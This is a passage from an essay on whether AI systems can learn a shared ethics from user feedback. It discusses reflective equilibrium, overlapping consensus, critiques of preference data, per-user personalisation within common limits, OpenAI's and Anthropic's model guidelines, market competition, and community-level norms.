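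Even one person can reach different moral conclusions depending on how cases are presented. Knight cites an experiment in which the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. This fits the kidney studies, in which people often changed their answers to close calls. A philosopher who knows about such effects can try to allow for them, but a system that learns from a user's corrections would need a record of the order in which she saw the cases.

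One way philosophers have tried to involve the public is to use people's judgments about particular cases but leave the search for principles to a philosopher, partly because most people don't have worked-out moral theories. Users' corrections would suit this approach quite well, since they are mostly reactions to particular cases. But the philosopher, or the developer, would decide which corrections to keep and which to overrule, and users would not adjust their own views in light of the principles.

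*A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a different conclusion from the same method. It expresses doubt that universal moral agreement is possible or even useful, and suggests that the people who train AI systems should work towards their own reflective equilibrium, so that each system learns a more coherent version of its trainers' morality. This would produce many ethics instead of a shared one, and would give the trainers a great deal of influence over everyone else, whose starting judgments might be no worse than theirs.

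### Agreement as a source of legitimacy

Gabriel thinks developers should look for fair principles instead of true ones. He accepts that people may be mistaken about ethics, and concludes that AI "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". But he doubts that any known moral theory captures the whole truth. Even someone who had found the truth probably couldn't persuade everyone else, because reasonable people hold different moral beliefs, and evidence and argument don't always change them. Building one doctrine into powerful AI would impose it on people who disagree, which could become a form of domination.

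The main alternative he considers is what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral and religious outlooks accept the same principles, each for their own reasons. Some support human rights because they believe life is sacred, some because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm. In the same way, Ana and Ben might both accept that an AI must never help anyone fabricate evidence against a colleague, Ana because fabricating evidence is dishonest and Ben because false accusations wreck teams.

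Such a consensus may be legitimate without being correct. A voter may think a tax unjust and still accept that a fairly elected government has the right to collect it. Similarly, Carla might think a rule in her chatbot is mistaken but accept it because people agreed on it through a fair process and it doesn't require her to give up her own outlook.

Whether an existing consensus meets this standard depends on who took part and what they agreed to. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. The documents also gave the principles different meanings. "Fairness" might mean only that a system treats people without bias, or it might also cover who gains and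 who loses from the technology. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that a global consensus has real value only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion.

A wider discussion would not solve the problem of the slaveholders. Gabriel says that developers may need to build in limits on oppressive practices even where those practices have widespread support. He is surely right, but then a local consensus is not the final authority, and developers need another standard for deciding when to overrule it. His standard is the assumption that people are free and equal, which the slaveholders reject. In his defence, every procedure must assume something about who takes part and on what terms. Gabriel's assumption is much weaker than a complete moral theory, and people with very different outlooks now share it.

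Rawls's veil of ignorance is a test of principles in which people imagine choosing them without knowing their own moral beliefs or the position they will have in society. Hardly anyone would choose slavery if they might be enslaved. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and would probably rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they might want humans to have opportunities for control, and might oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and those who lose.

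These principles would restrict what a model may do, but they don't settle what Carla should do about a padded receipt. Nobody has made the agreement either, so someone has to work out what people would choose. Carla could object that she never made that choice, so it doesn't give a developer her permission.

### Why preferences may be the wrong material

The arguments so far mostly concern moral judgments, but preference training uses choices between answers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that such preferences are a poor basis for an ethics. They call a preference a "thin" concept because it shows only that one option ranked above another, not whether the person liked that option more, judged it better overall, or was just disposed to pick it. Concepts such as honesty and helpfulness are "thick" because they describe an act as well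 as evaluating it.

On their account, people construct preferences from such values in three stages. They evaluate the options by each value, weigh the values against each other if they can, and then decide. Carla might consider reporting her colleague honest but disloyal, then decide that disloyalty matters more in this case. Her low rating shows only her decision, but a system would also need to know the values behind it to predict her view of other cases.

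Sometimes people can't complete the second stage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two, yet not be indifferent between them. A training method that makes her pick one will record a preference she doesn't have, and combining many such choices won't make them more informative.

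Choices also don't show by themselves whether the person is making a mistake. A standard formula for imperfect choice says that the probability of choosing c is proportional to

e^(β × U(c)),

where U(c) is how much the person values c and β is how reliably she chooses what she values. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves the product unchanged. The same choices therefore fit a woman who usually gets what she wants and a woman with the opposite values who usually defeats her own aims. The second description sounds absurd, but only because of what we already assume about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building in the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would give more weight to decisions that someone had thought about for longer.

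The usual theory of rational choice doesn't help to identify morally acceptable preferences either. It only requires a person's preferences to be consistent (someone who prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A, for example), so a slaveholder's preferences could meet all its conditions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. They think annotators' comparisons already reflect such standards more than developers assume. Someone choosing the better of two answers is often judging which one better meets a standard such as helpfulness, rather than saying what she wants for herself. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this interpretation and adds that the judgments soon become outdated, because the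 deployed model keeps using a fixed snapshot while its users and the world change.

If this interpretation is right, Carla's low rating may reflect how she thinks an assistant should behave and be little evidence about the ethics of expense fraud. She might think that reporting the colleague is right but that a chatbot shouldn't tell her so. Combining millions of these ratings could then produce a good set of manners for an assistant, which a developer might mistake for a shared morality.

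The obvious objection is that people will also disagree about what makes a good assistant, so developers would face the same problems combining their views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply in part that different systems can follow different standards, and that people can negotiate standards without adding up their preferences. What makes a good assistant is also a narrower question, which should make agreement easier, as it did for participants in the moral graph project who disagreed about abortion. Ana, Ben and Carla could probably all accept that a good assistant asks how much money is involved and doesn't assume that the colleague is guilty, but they would still need their own views about whether to report him.

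### What would count as success

Whether any of this would make a shared ethics morally sound depends partly on what makes moral claims right. Philosophers disagree about that, and three common views imply different tests for soundness.

| View | What makes a moral claim right | When a shared ethics succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes | When it matches those facts |
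| Constructivism | What people would accept through suitable reasoning or agreement | When it would survive that process |
| Relativism | The standards of a particular person or society | When it matches the standards of those it applies to |

For a realist, agreement can only be evidence of what is right. The slaveholding society was wrong however many people agreed, and a lone dissenter could have been right. A realist can still value the jury theorem and reflective equilibrium as ways of finding the truth, and Knight notes that the philosopher David Brink combines reflective equilibrium with realism. But the realist needs a reason to think people's judgments tend towards the moral facts, and counting more judgments can't provide one.

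For a constructivist such as Rawls, agreement reached under the right conditions is part of what makes a principle right, not just evidence that it is. An agreement that left out the enslaved, or that people accepted because a persuasive chatbot had worn them down, wouldn't qualify. A constructivist would want to know how people had reached their views and whether everyone affected could accept the result, neither of which can be determined from the number of satisfied users.

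Relativists judge a moral view by the standards of a society or of an individual. If society sets the standard, a slaveholding society's ethics is right for that society, and outsiders can condemn it only by their own standards. Many people consider that a good reason to reject relativism. Gabriel also warns that a naive version of relativism would let whoever governs a territory decide how people there use AI.

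Some relativists hold that each person's own standards determine what is right for them. On this view, a model that fits Carla's considered values gives her morally sound advice. Fitting her raw corrections wouldn't be enough, because she can misapply her own standards when she is tired or misinformed. These relativists have little reason to want a shared ethics, because an average of Ana's, Ben's and Carla's standards might not be right for any of them.

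## Could each user keep a separate ethics within common limits?

A developer could keep Ana's, Ben's and Carla's standards separate by letting each person's model follow that person's values. Common limits, which are rules that apply to every user and that no correction can change, would handle conflicts. The developer wouldn't have to be a relativist to do this. Nobody would need to combine the three views on padded receipts, so voting cycles wouldn't arise. But someone would still have to write the limits, which would have to protect people such as the colleague, who takes no part in the conversation about him.

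### Limits in three layers

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, divide the limits into three layers. At the top is the law, which forbids content such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Below it, each developer sets further limits, for reasons that can include ethics, community norms and profit. One developer might let users create a model with far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only more centrist positions. Users decide the rest, and no layer can permit what a higher one forbids. A user's freedom is therefore the overlap (∩) of three things:

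what the model can do ∩ what the law allows ∩ what the developer allows.

The scheme is more specific than Gârbacea's bounded personalisation because it assigns each limit to somebody. Kirk and colleagues also list the possible benefits and risks of personalised models for people.

| | Possible benefits | Possible risks |
|---|---|---|
| For the user | Faster answers; more useful answers; respect for the user's values; control over the technology; a feeling of companionship | Unpaid effort spent on feedback; dependence; stronger biases; profiling; treating the model as a person; loss of privacy |
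| For society | Better service for people whom current models serve badly; a wider range of worldviews; more participation in shaping AI; higher productivity | Unequal access; polarisation; malicious use; job losses; environmental costs |

They don't rank these by likelihood or severity, and they draw much of their evidence from social media, search engines and recommendation systems. Many of the benefits come with a matching risk. For example, people may depend more on a more useful model. The work of giving feedback also falls unevenly. Someone who already agrees with the default model has little to correct, while a member of a minority may have to correct it repeatedly to get the same service.

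The layers determine who may set a limit, but not what the limit should be. Advice to overlook a padded receipt is unlikely to break a law, and few developers would forbid it, so Carla decides, even though her employer bears the cost. The top layer is also only as good as the law, so in a slaveholding society it would have protected slavery.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can change some of the company's rules for its models more easily than others.

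| Kind of rule | Example | How a user can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Refuse to help make a bomb | Not at all |
| User-level default | Be truthful and objective | Only by an explicit instruction |
| Guideline-level default | Tone and style | By an instruction, or by hints the model picks up |

The hard rules mostly forbid actions such as contributing to catastrophic risks or breaking the law. OpenAI wants to keep them few, arguing that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. A user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should therefore get one without a lecture.

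OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's previous *Model Spec* (2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool" and put users' freedom first among its principles. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the new version's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

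The most important rule for personalised alignment is that a model should adopt a particular perspective only when the user asks for it, not because it thinks the user wants to hear it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports this rule and says the model should still learn the user's preferred style from feedback and context. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court decision and should get both sides' arguments unless he has explicitly requested a partisan view.

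This seems to allow only part of the original proposal. ChatGPT can follow Carla if she types "treat small expense frauds as trivial" into her settings, but it probably shouldn't adopt that view just because she gives ten answers a low rating. A system that learned her ethics from corrections would adopt it. The rule makes flattery less likely and keeps changes visible, but it gives less influence to users who can't put their values into words.

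The boundary is also unclear. Infobae reports an example in which a model comparing job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. Carla's leniency could count as such a priority or as a perspective she has to request.

Some of the new examples protect people other than the user. In one that Clubic describes, a user tells ChatGPT to use any means to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family. In another, it writes a birthday invitation for the user's friend Leo, who has recently stopped drinking, and doesn't mention his sobriety. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with hard cases. These two seem easy, and neither would help a model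 decide what to say about the receipts. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to create biological weapons. In most other cases, Claude should weigh the benefits of helping against the possible harms, including harms to third parties. If a risk falls only on a user who accepts it, that counts in favour of helping. Businesses that build on Claude can change its defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can change them within the limits those businesses set. Judgment can deal with cases that no rule covers, but it makes it harder for Carla to predict which of her views the model will follow.

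### Constitutions that users choose

In 2025 Nell Watson and colleagues described a system that gives users more choice. Users select "creed constitutions", sets of rules that might express a religion or a way of life, and decide how strictly each should apply. Before an AI agent acts, a separate model called a superego checks its plan against the chosen creeds and against a "universal ethical floor", which is the same for everyone. If Carla had chosen a creed that put loyalty to colleagues first, the superego could stop an agent from emailing the finance department about a padded receipt.

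Carla could read a creed before choosing it, which she can't do with trained weights. But a creed written for a group may not match her values well, and she would still need a way to correct it. Watson and colleagues reported that the superego reduced harm scores on standard safety tests by up to 98.3 per cent. Those tests mostly contain requests that any responsible developer would want a model to refuse, so the result is evidence about the common limits. It is little evidence of how faithfully the system follows a creed, or of what should happen when two users' creeds conflict.

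### When other people bear the cost

In 2022 Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguished direct from social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues the goals of the person or organisation operating it, while a socially aligned system also accounts for its effects on everyone else. Carla's model could pursue her goals perfectly and still be socially misaligned, because some of her choices harm people whose interests she ignores. Economists call such harms negative externalities, and societies usually control them through norms, laws or taxes.

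Philosophers and lawyers have had much the same argument about self-driving cars. In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor explored the idea of an "ethical knob", which would let passengers decide how their car should behave in an unavoidable accident. The settings would range from putting other people's lives first, through giving everyone equal weight, to putting the passengers first. The passenger would be responsible for the moral choice, and the manufacturer would only have to make sure that the car followed it.

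Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same year for a single mandatory setting that minimises total harm. They thought letting people choose would probably create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone makes the choice that is best for themselves and ends up worse off as a result. The table illustrates this dilemma with invented numbers for your yearly chance of dying in a car accident, per 100,000.

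| | Everyone else's car minimises total deaths | Everyone else's car protects its own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises total deaths | 2 | 5 |
| Your car protects you | 1 | 4 |

Choosing the selfish setting cuts your risk by one, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, everyone faces a risk of 4, and anyone who switches back alone raises their own risk to 5. Making the death-minimising setting mandatory would reduce everyone's risk to 2, so even people who cared only about themselves would have a reason to vote for it.

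The argument works only if the numbers have roughly this pattern. If protecting passengers hardly endangered anyone else, people could safely choose for themselves. The argument also works best for people who face similar risks. A pedestrian who never travels by car would suffer from other people's selfish settings without having a setting of her own to choose. This strengthens the case for a mandatory rule, but for reasons that have little to do with drivers' interests. People who believe that a car must never steer into a bystander, even to save two passengers, might also reject the mandatory setting even though it made them safer.

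A government could also charge drivers for the selfish setting. Drivers who valued the extra safety less than the money would then switch without a ban. But the government would have to decide how much other people's safety was worth, and rich drivers could still buy priority for themselves.

The expense case is a weaker example of the same problem. If every employee's model advises silence, each employee avoids an awkward conversation, but small frauds may spread until the company checks every claim and cuts everyone's bonus. This risk hardly justifies requiring every model to give the same answer, partly because Carla can still reject the advice. The case for a common rule would be stronger if her AI acted for her, for example by approving the colleague's claim itself.

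### Competition between providers

Users may also need protection from the companies that supply the models. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition could provide it, even if no company shares its users' interests. In their mathematical model, each company decides how its AI will talk to people, and each user then picks the company whose AI helps her most.

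The result depends on a condition called Weak Market Alignment. Let F(j, i) be how much provider j likes what user i ends up doing in the circumstances. The condition requires that

provider j's benefit = Σᵢ λ(j, i) × F(j, i) + a constant

user i's benefit = Σⱼ w(j, i) × F(j, i) + a constant,

with none of the weights λ or w below zero. In words, a provider's interests must divide into a separate part for each user, and each user's interests must be a blend of what the providers want from her. Only some of the providers in the market have to meet the condition.

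Suppose two drug companies each offer a chatbot to doctors, who have to prescribe one company's drug or the other's. A company gains one point if the patient recovers and another if the doctor prescribes its drug. Exactly one company makes the sale, so the companies' biases cancel when their points are added together. The total then depends only on whether the patient recovers, which is what the doctor wants. If both companies profited from the same drug, the biases would not cancel and the condition would fail.

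Collina and colleagues prove that when the condition holds and providers can treat users differently, each user does at least as well in every Nash equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what all the qualifying providers know. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no provider could gain by changing only its own behaviour. If a doctor were getting worse advice than the perfectly aligned provider would give, either company could win her over by offering that better advice. In equilibrium neither company would gain by doing so, which means neither would benefit from the choices she would then make. But her interests are a blend of theirs, so she couldn't benefit either, which contradicts the assumption that the advice was better.

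If the condition holds only approximately, a user can lose up to

2ε_U + 2ε_P × μ,

where ε_U and ε_P are the errors in describing the user's and the providers' interests. The number μ adds up w/λ over the relevant providers, so it is large when the providers whose wishes matter most to her benefit care little about what she does. The guarantee may therefore be weakest for people whom companies have little reason to serve.

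The guarantee fails if each provider has to treat all users alike. In the counterexample, two users want the same information and both providers have it. Each provider would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Neither can tell one user without telling both, so neither reveals anything, and the users get almost no benefit. Without personalisation, new users can also leave existing users worse off. In another example, the first user's benefit falls from 1 to two thirds when a second user arrives. Existing users keep their guarantee if providers can personalise.

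Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is realistic using American opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Blends of several models matched a group's opinions better than the best single model, and the match improved with more models. Some groups remained harder to match than others. But these models weren't competing for users, and the researchers measured average errors, whereas the theorem concerns the worst case.

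The theory also assumes that users can tell which provider serves them best, which is doubtful given that people rate flattering chatbots more highly. More importantly, it assumes that a user's benefit depends only on her own action and the circumstances, not on what other users do. The theory therefore can't represent the car dilemma, in which each driver's safety depends on everyone else's settings. Competition could give every driver the selfish car she wanted and leave them all in more danger.

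### Advocates that bargain for their users

Personal AIs might deal with such conflicts by negotiating. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people have clear rights and bargaining costs nothing, they can reach an efficient agreement about harms. Suppose Ben's night-time drone deliveries are worth £5 to him and cost his neighbour £20 in lost sleep. Her AI could offer his AI £10 to stop them, and both people would gain. Bargaining over every small nuisance would be too much trouble for people, but AI advocates could do it with little effort.

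However, this assumes that Ben has a right to make noise. If his neighbour has a right to quiet, Ben would have to pay her at least £20, which he wouldn't do. The deliveries stop either way, but a common rule has to decide who pays. Bargaining also leaves out anyone who isn't represented. Carla's colleague doesn't know that she is discussing him with an AI, so he can't offer her anything. Many people would also object to letting him buy her silence.

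*Guardian Angels* (Gwern Branwen, 2026) proposes a more ambitious kind of personal AI, a "guardian angel" trained on one person's emails, chats and writing until it could imitate that person's values and preferences. It would keep updating its weights as it worked and would ask its user questions when unsure, many at first but eventually only a few hard ones a day. Besides doing its user's work, it would screen messages for scams and propaganda. Branwen has founded a company to build such systems and was planning a first prototype trained on Branwen's own writing, so there is no evidence yet that they work.

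One of the proposal's main principles is "mental sovereignty", which means that a guardian angel should not manipulate or guide its user in any way that doesn't derive from the user. Branwen accepts that constitutions and terms of service may have a place in other widely used systems, but wants no such pressure inside the guardian angel, and says that a user's ethics are not the developer's problem. This gives users much more freedom than Kirk and colleagues do, since it largely removes the developer's layer of limits. It would protect Carla's unusual views from a company's disapproval, but also a fraudster's plans.

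Other people would then have to rely on the law and on their own guardian angels. Branwen suggests that designers should first aim for a system costing more than $1,000 a month, with cheaper versions to follow. Until those arrived, people who could afford the system might have a large advantage over those who couldn't.

A guardian angel could also take part in politics for its user and refer a question back to them when it was uncertain. Branwen imagines simulated members of the US Congress holding an emergency debate at 4 a.m. Such stand-ins could make consultation much faster, but they wouldn't supply a method for combining the results. If the guardian angels of Ana, Ben and Carla faithfully reported the three rankings that produced a voting cycle, the cycle would remain. Branwen presents guardian angels as one part of a society's defences and doesn't claim to have solved the larger problem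 of alignment.

### Communities and personal universes

Other proposals give communities a role between the individual and humanity. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, an informal essay on an online forum, suggests that each community could share a model, with members' feedback continually adjusting some of its weights. Every model would also receive weaker feedback from all of humanity. A religious community's model could endorse its own observances, while feedback from everyone else would make it hard for any model to endorse terrorism.

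A small calculation shows a difficulty. Suppose a community rates a practice at +9 and humanity rates it at −3, and the model uses

score = (1 − w) × community's rating + w × humanity's rating.

If w is 0.1, the score is 7.8 and the model still firmly endorses the practice. Humanity's feedback reverses this only when w is above 0.75. But the numbers would be the same whether the practice was cruel or merely strange, so a w large enough to stop the cruelty would also suppress harmless customs that seem strange. Such feedback pulls every community towards the majority without setting a definite limit.

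The essay also warns that a model might start to treat popularity as truth. It suggests training models to point out controversial assumptions instead of punishing unpopular opinions. If 90 per cent of people think eating meat is fine and a user disagrees, the model should reason from her premise without constantly reopening the debate, but mention the premise when a conclusion depends on it. This would protect dissenters and keep them aware of other views, but it wouldn't stop anyone from acting on a harmful view.

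Joel Leibo and colleagues argued in 2025 for a patchwork of local norms. They reject the assumption that reasonable people would eventually agree about morality under ideal conditions, and compare society to a quilt that people keep mending. They think an AI system should learn what is appropriate in each setting, and that communities should be able to customise it and revise their norms. They would spread authority across many overlapping institutions. A model might then advise an accountant differently from a volunteer at a village fête, because accountancy has strict rules about fraud.

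People already manage many disagreements in roughly this way. But people belong to several communities at once, and Carla's profession, employer and friends may each expect something different. A local norm can also oppress people inside the community, as it did in the slaveholding society. Somebody then needs authority from outside the patch to overrule the norm, or at least to help people leave.

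In 2019, Roman Yampolskiy proposed an extreme form of separation called "personal universes", in which a superintelligent system would give each person a simulated world designed around that person's values. This would replace the problem of satisfying everyone at once with many easier problems of satisfying one person each. People with compatible values could share a world if they wanted company.

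In such a world, Carla could let every padded receipt go without costing a real employer anything. Yet even completely separate worlds would need common rules, because the simulations would all run on real computers. People would have to share energy and computing power and prevent attacks on one another's worlds. If the simulated inhabitants were conscious, they would be third parties too, and a user whose values included cruelty would need limits even inside his own universe.

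### Whether the limits already require a shared ethics

A critic can object that all these proposals are circular, because they avoid combining people's values for advice but have to combine them to choose the limits that bind everyone. Kirk and colleagues accept that setting the limits is "inherently a normative decision" and sketch how different philosophers might do it. John Stuart Mill's harm principle might allow any personalisation that doesn't harm others. A Kantian might add that personalisation mustn't infringe anyone's dignity, while Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas might require it to enhance the common good. A racist joke that a user reads alone could pass the first test and fail the other two.

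Choosing Mill's principle wouldn't end the disagreement, because people also differ over what counts as harm and whose harm counts. Two users could accept the principle and still disagree about whether an abortion harms another person or whether the suffering of a farmed chicken matters. They might also disagree about whether Carla's colleague is wrongfully harmed if he loses his job for something he did.

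OpenAI doesn't claim that its rules are neutral, and says that more intelligent models won't settle these questions because deciding what is helpful and safe involves value judgments. The forum essay likewise acknowledges that widely shared norms are still particular values that exclude others. It favors AI that protects each person's freedom to live by their own beliefs, as long as everyone else has the same freedom, but concedes that this position isn't neutral either.

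The best reply is that people need to agree on much less to share limits than to share a complete ethics. They can accept the same rule for different reasons, as in an overlapping consensus, and still disagree about matters such as padded receipts.

This is also a reason to keep the list short. Suppose 98 per cent of people accept each rule and their objections to different rules are independent. About 90 per cent would then accept every rule on a list of five, but only 36 per cent would accept every rule on a list of 50. Real objections probably cluster, so 36 per cent may be too low, but each extra rule still gives somebody a new reason to object.

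More precise rules may make agreement easier or harder. OpenAI reports that its staff often reached real consensus once they had written down the trade-offs clearly. But people who work for one company probably have more in common than its users do. Making the vague rules from the public consultations more precise might have revealed disagreement instead.

The reply fails when people agree on the words of a rule but not on whom it protects. The forum essay suggests that rules found in many cultures, such as the one against stealing, may often have applied only within the tribe. The slaveholders could have accepted "do not harm other people" and denied that the enslaved counted as people. A developer who overrules them needs a moral standard that they don't share, such as Gabriel's assumption that people are free and equal. The circularity objection is then correct, because the scheme depends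 on a piece of shared ethics that the developer has to defend on moral grounds and impose on people who reject it.

People can't always leave a disputed question to private choice, either. Cars on the same road need compatible settings, and people who disagree about whether a car may sacrifice its passengers can't all get the rule they want. Even having no rule favours somebody. For example, if no common limit covers petty expense fraud, Carla's model follows her view of it, and her employer pays for a decision it had no part in.
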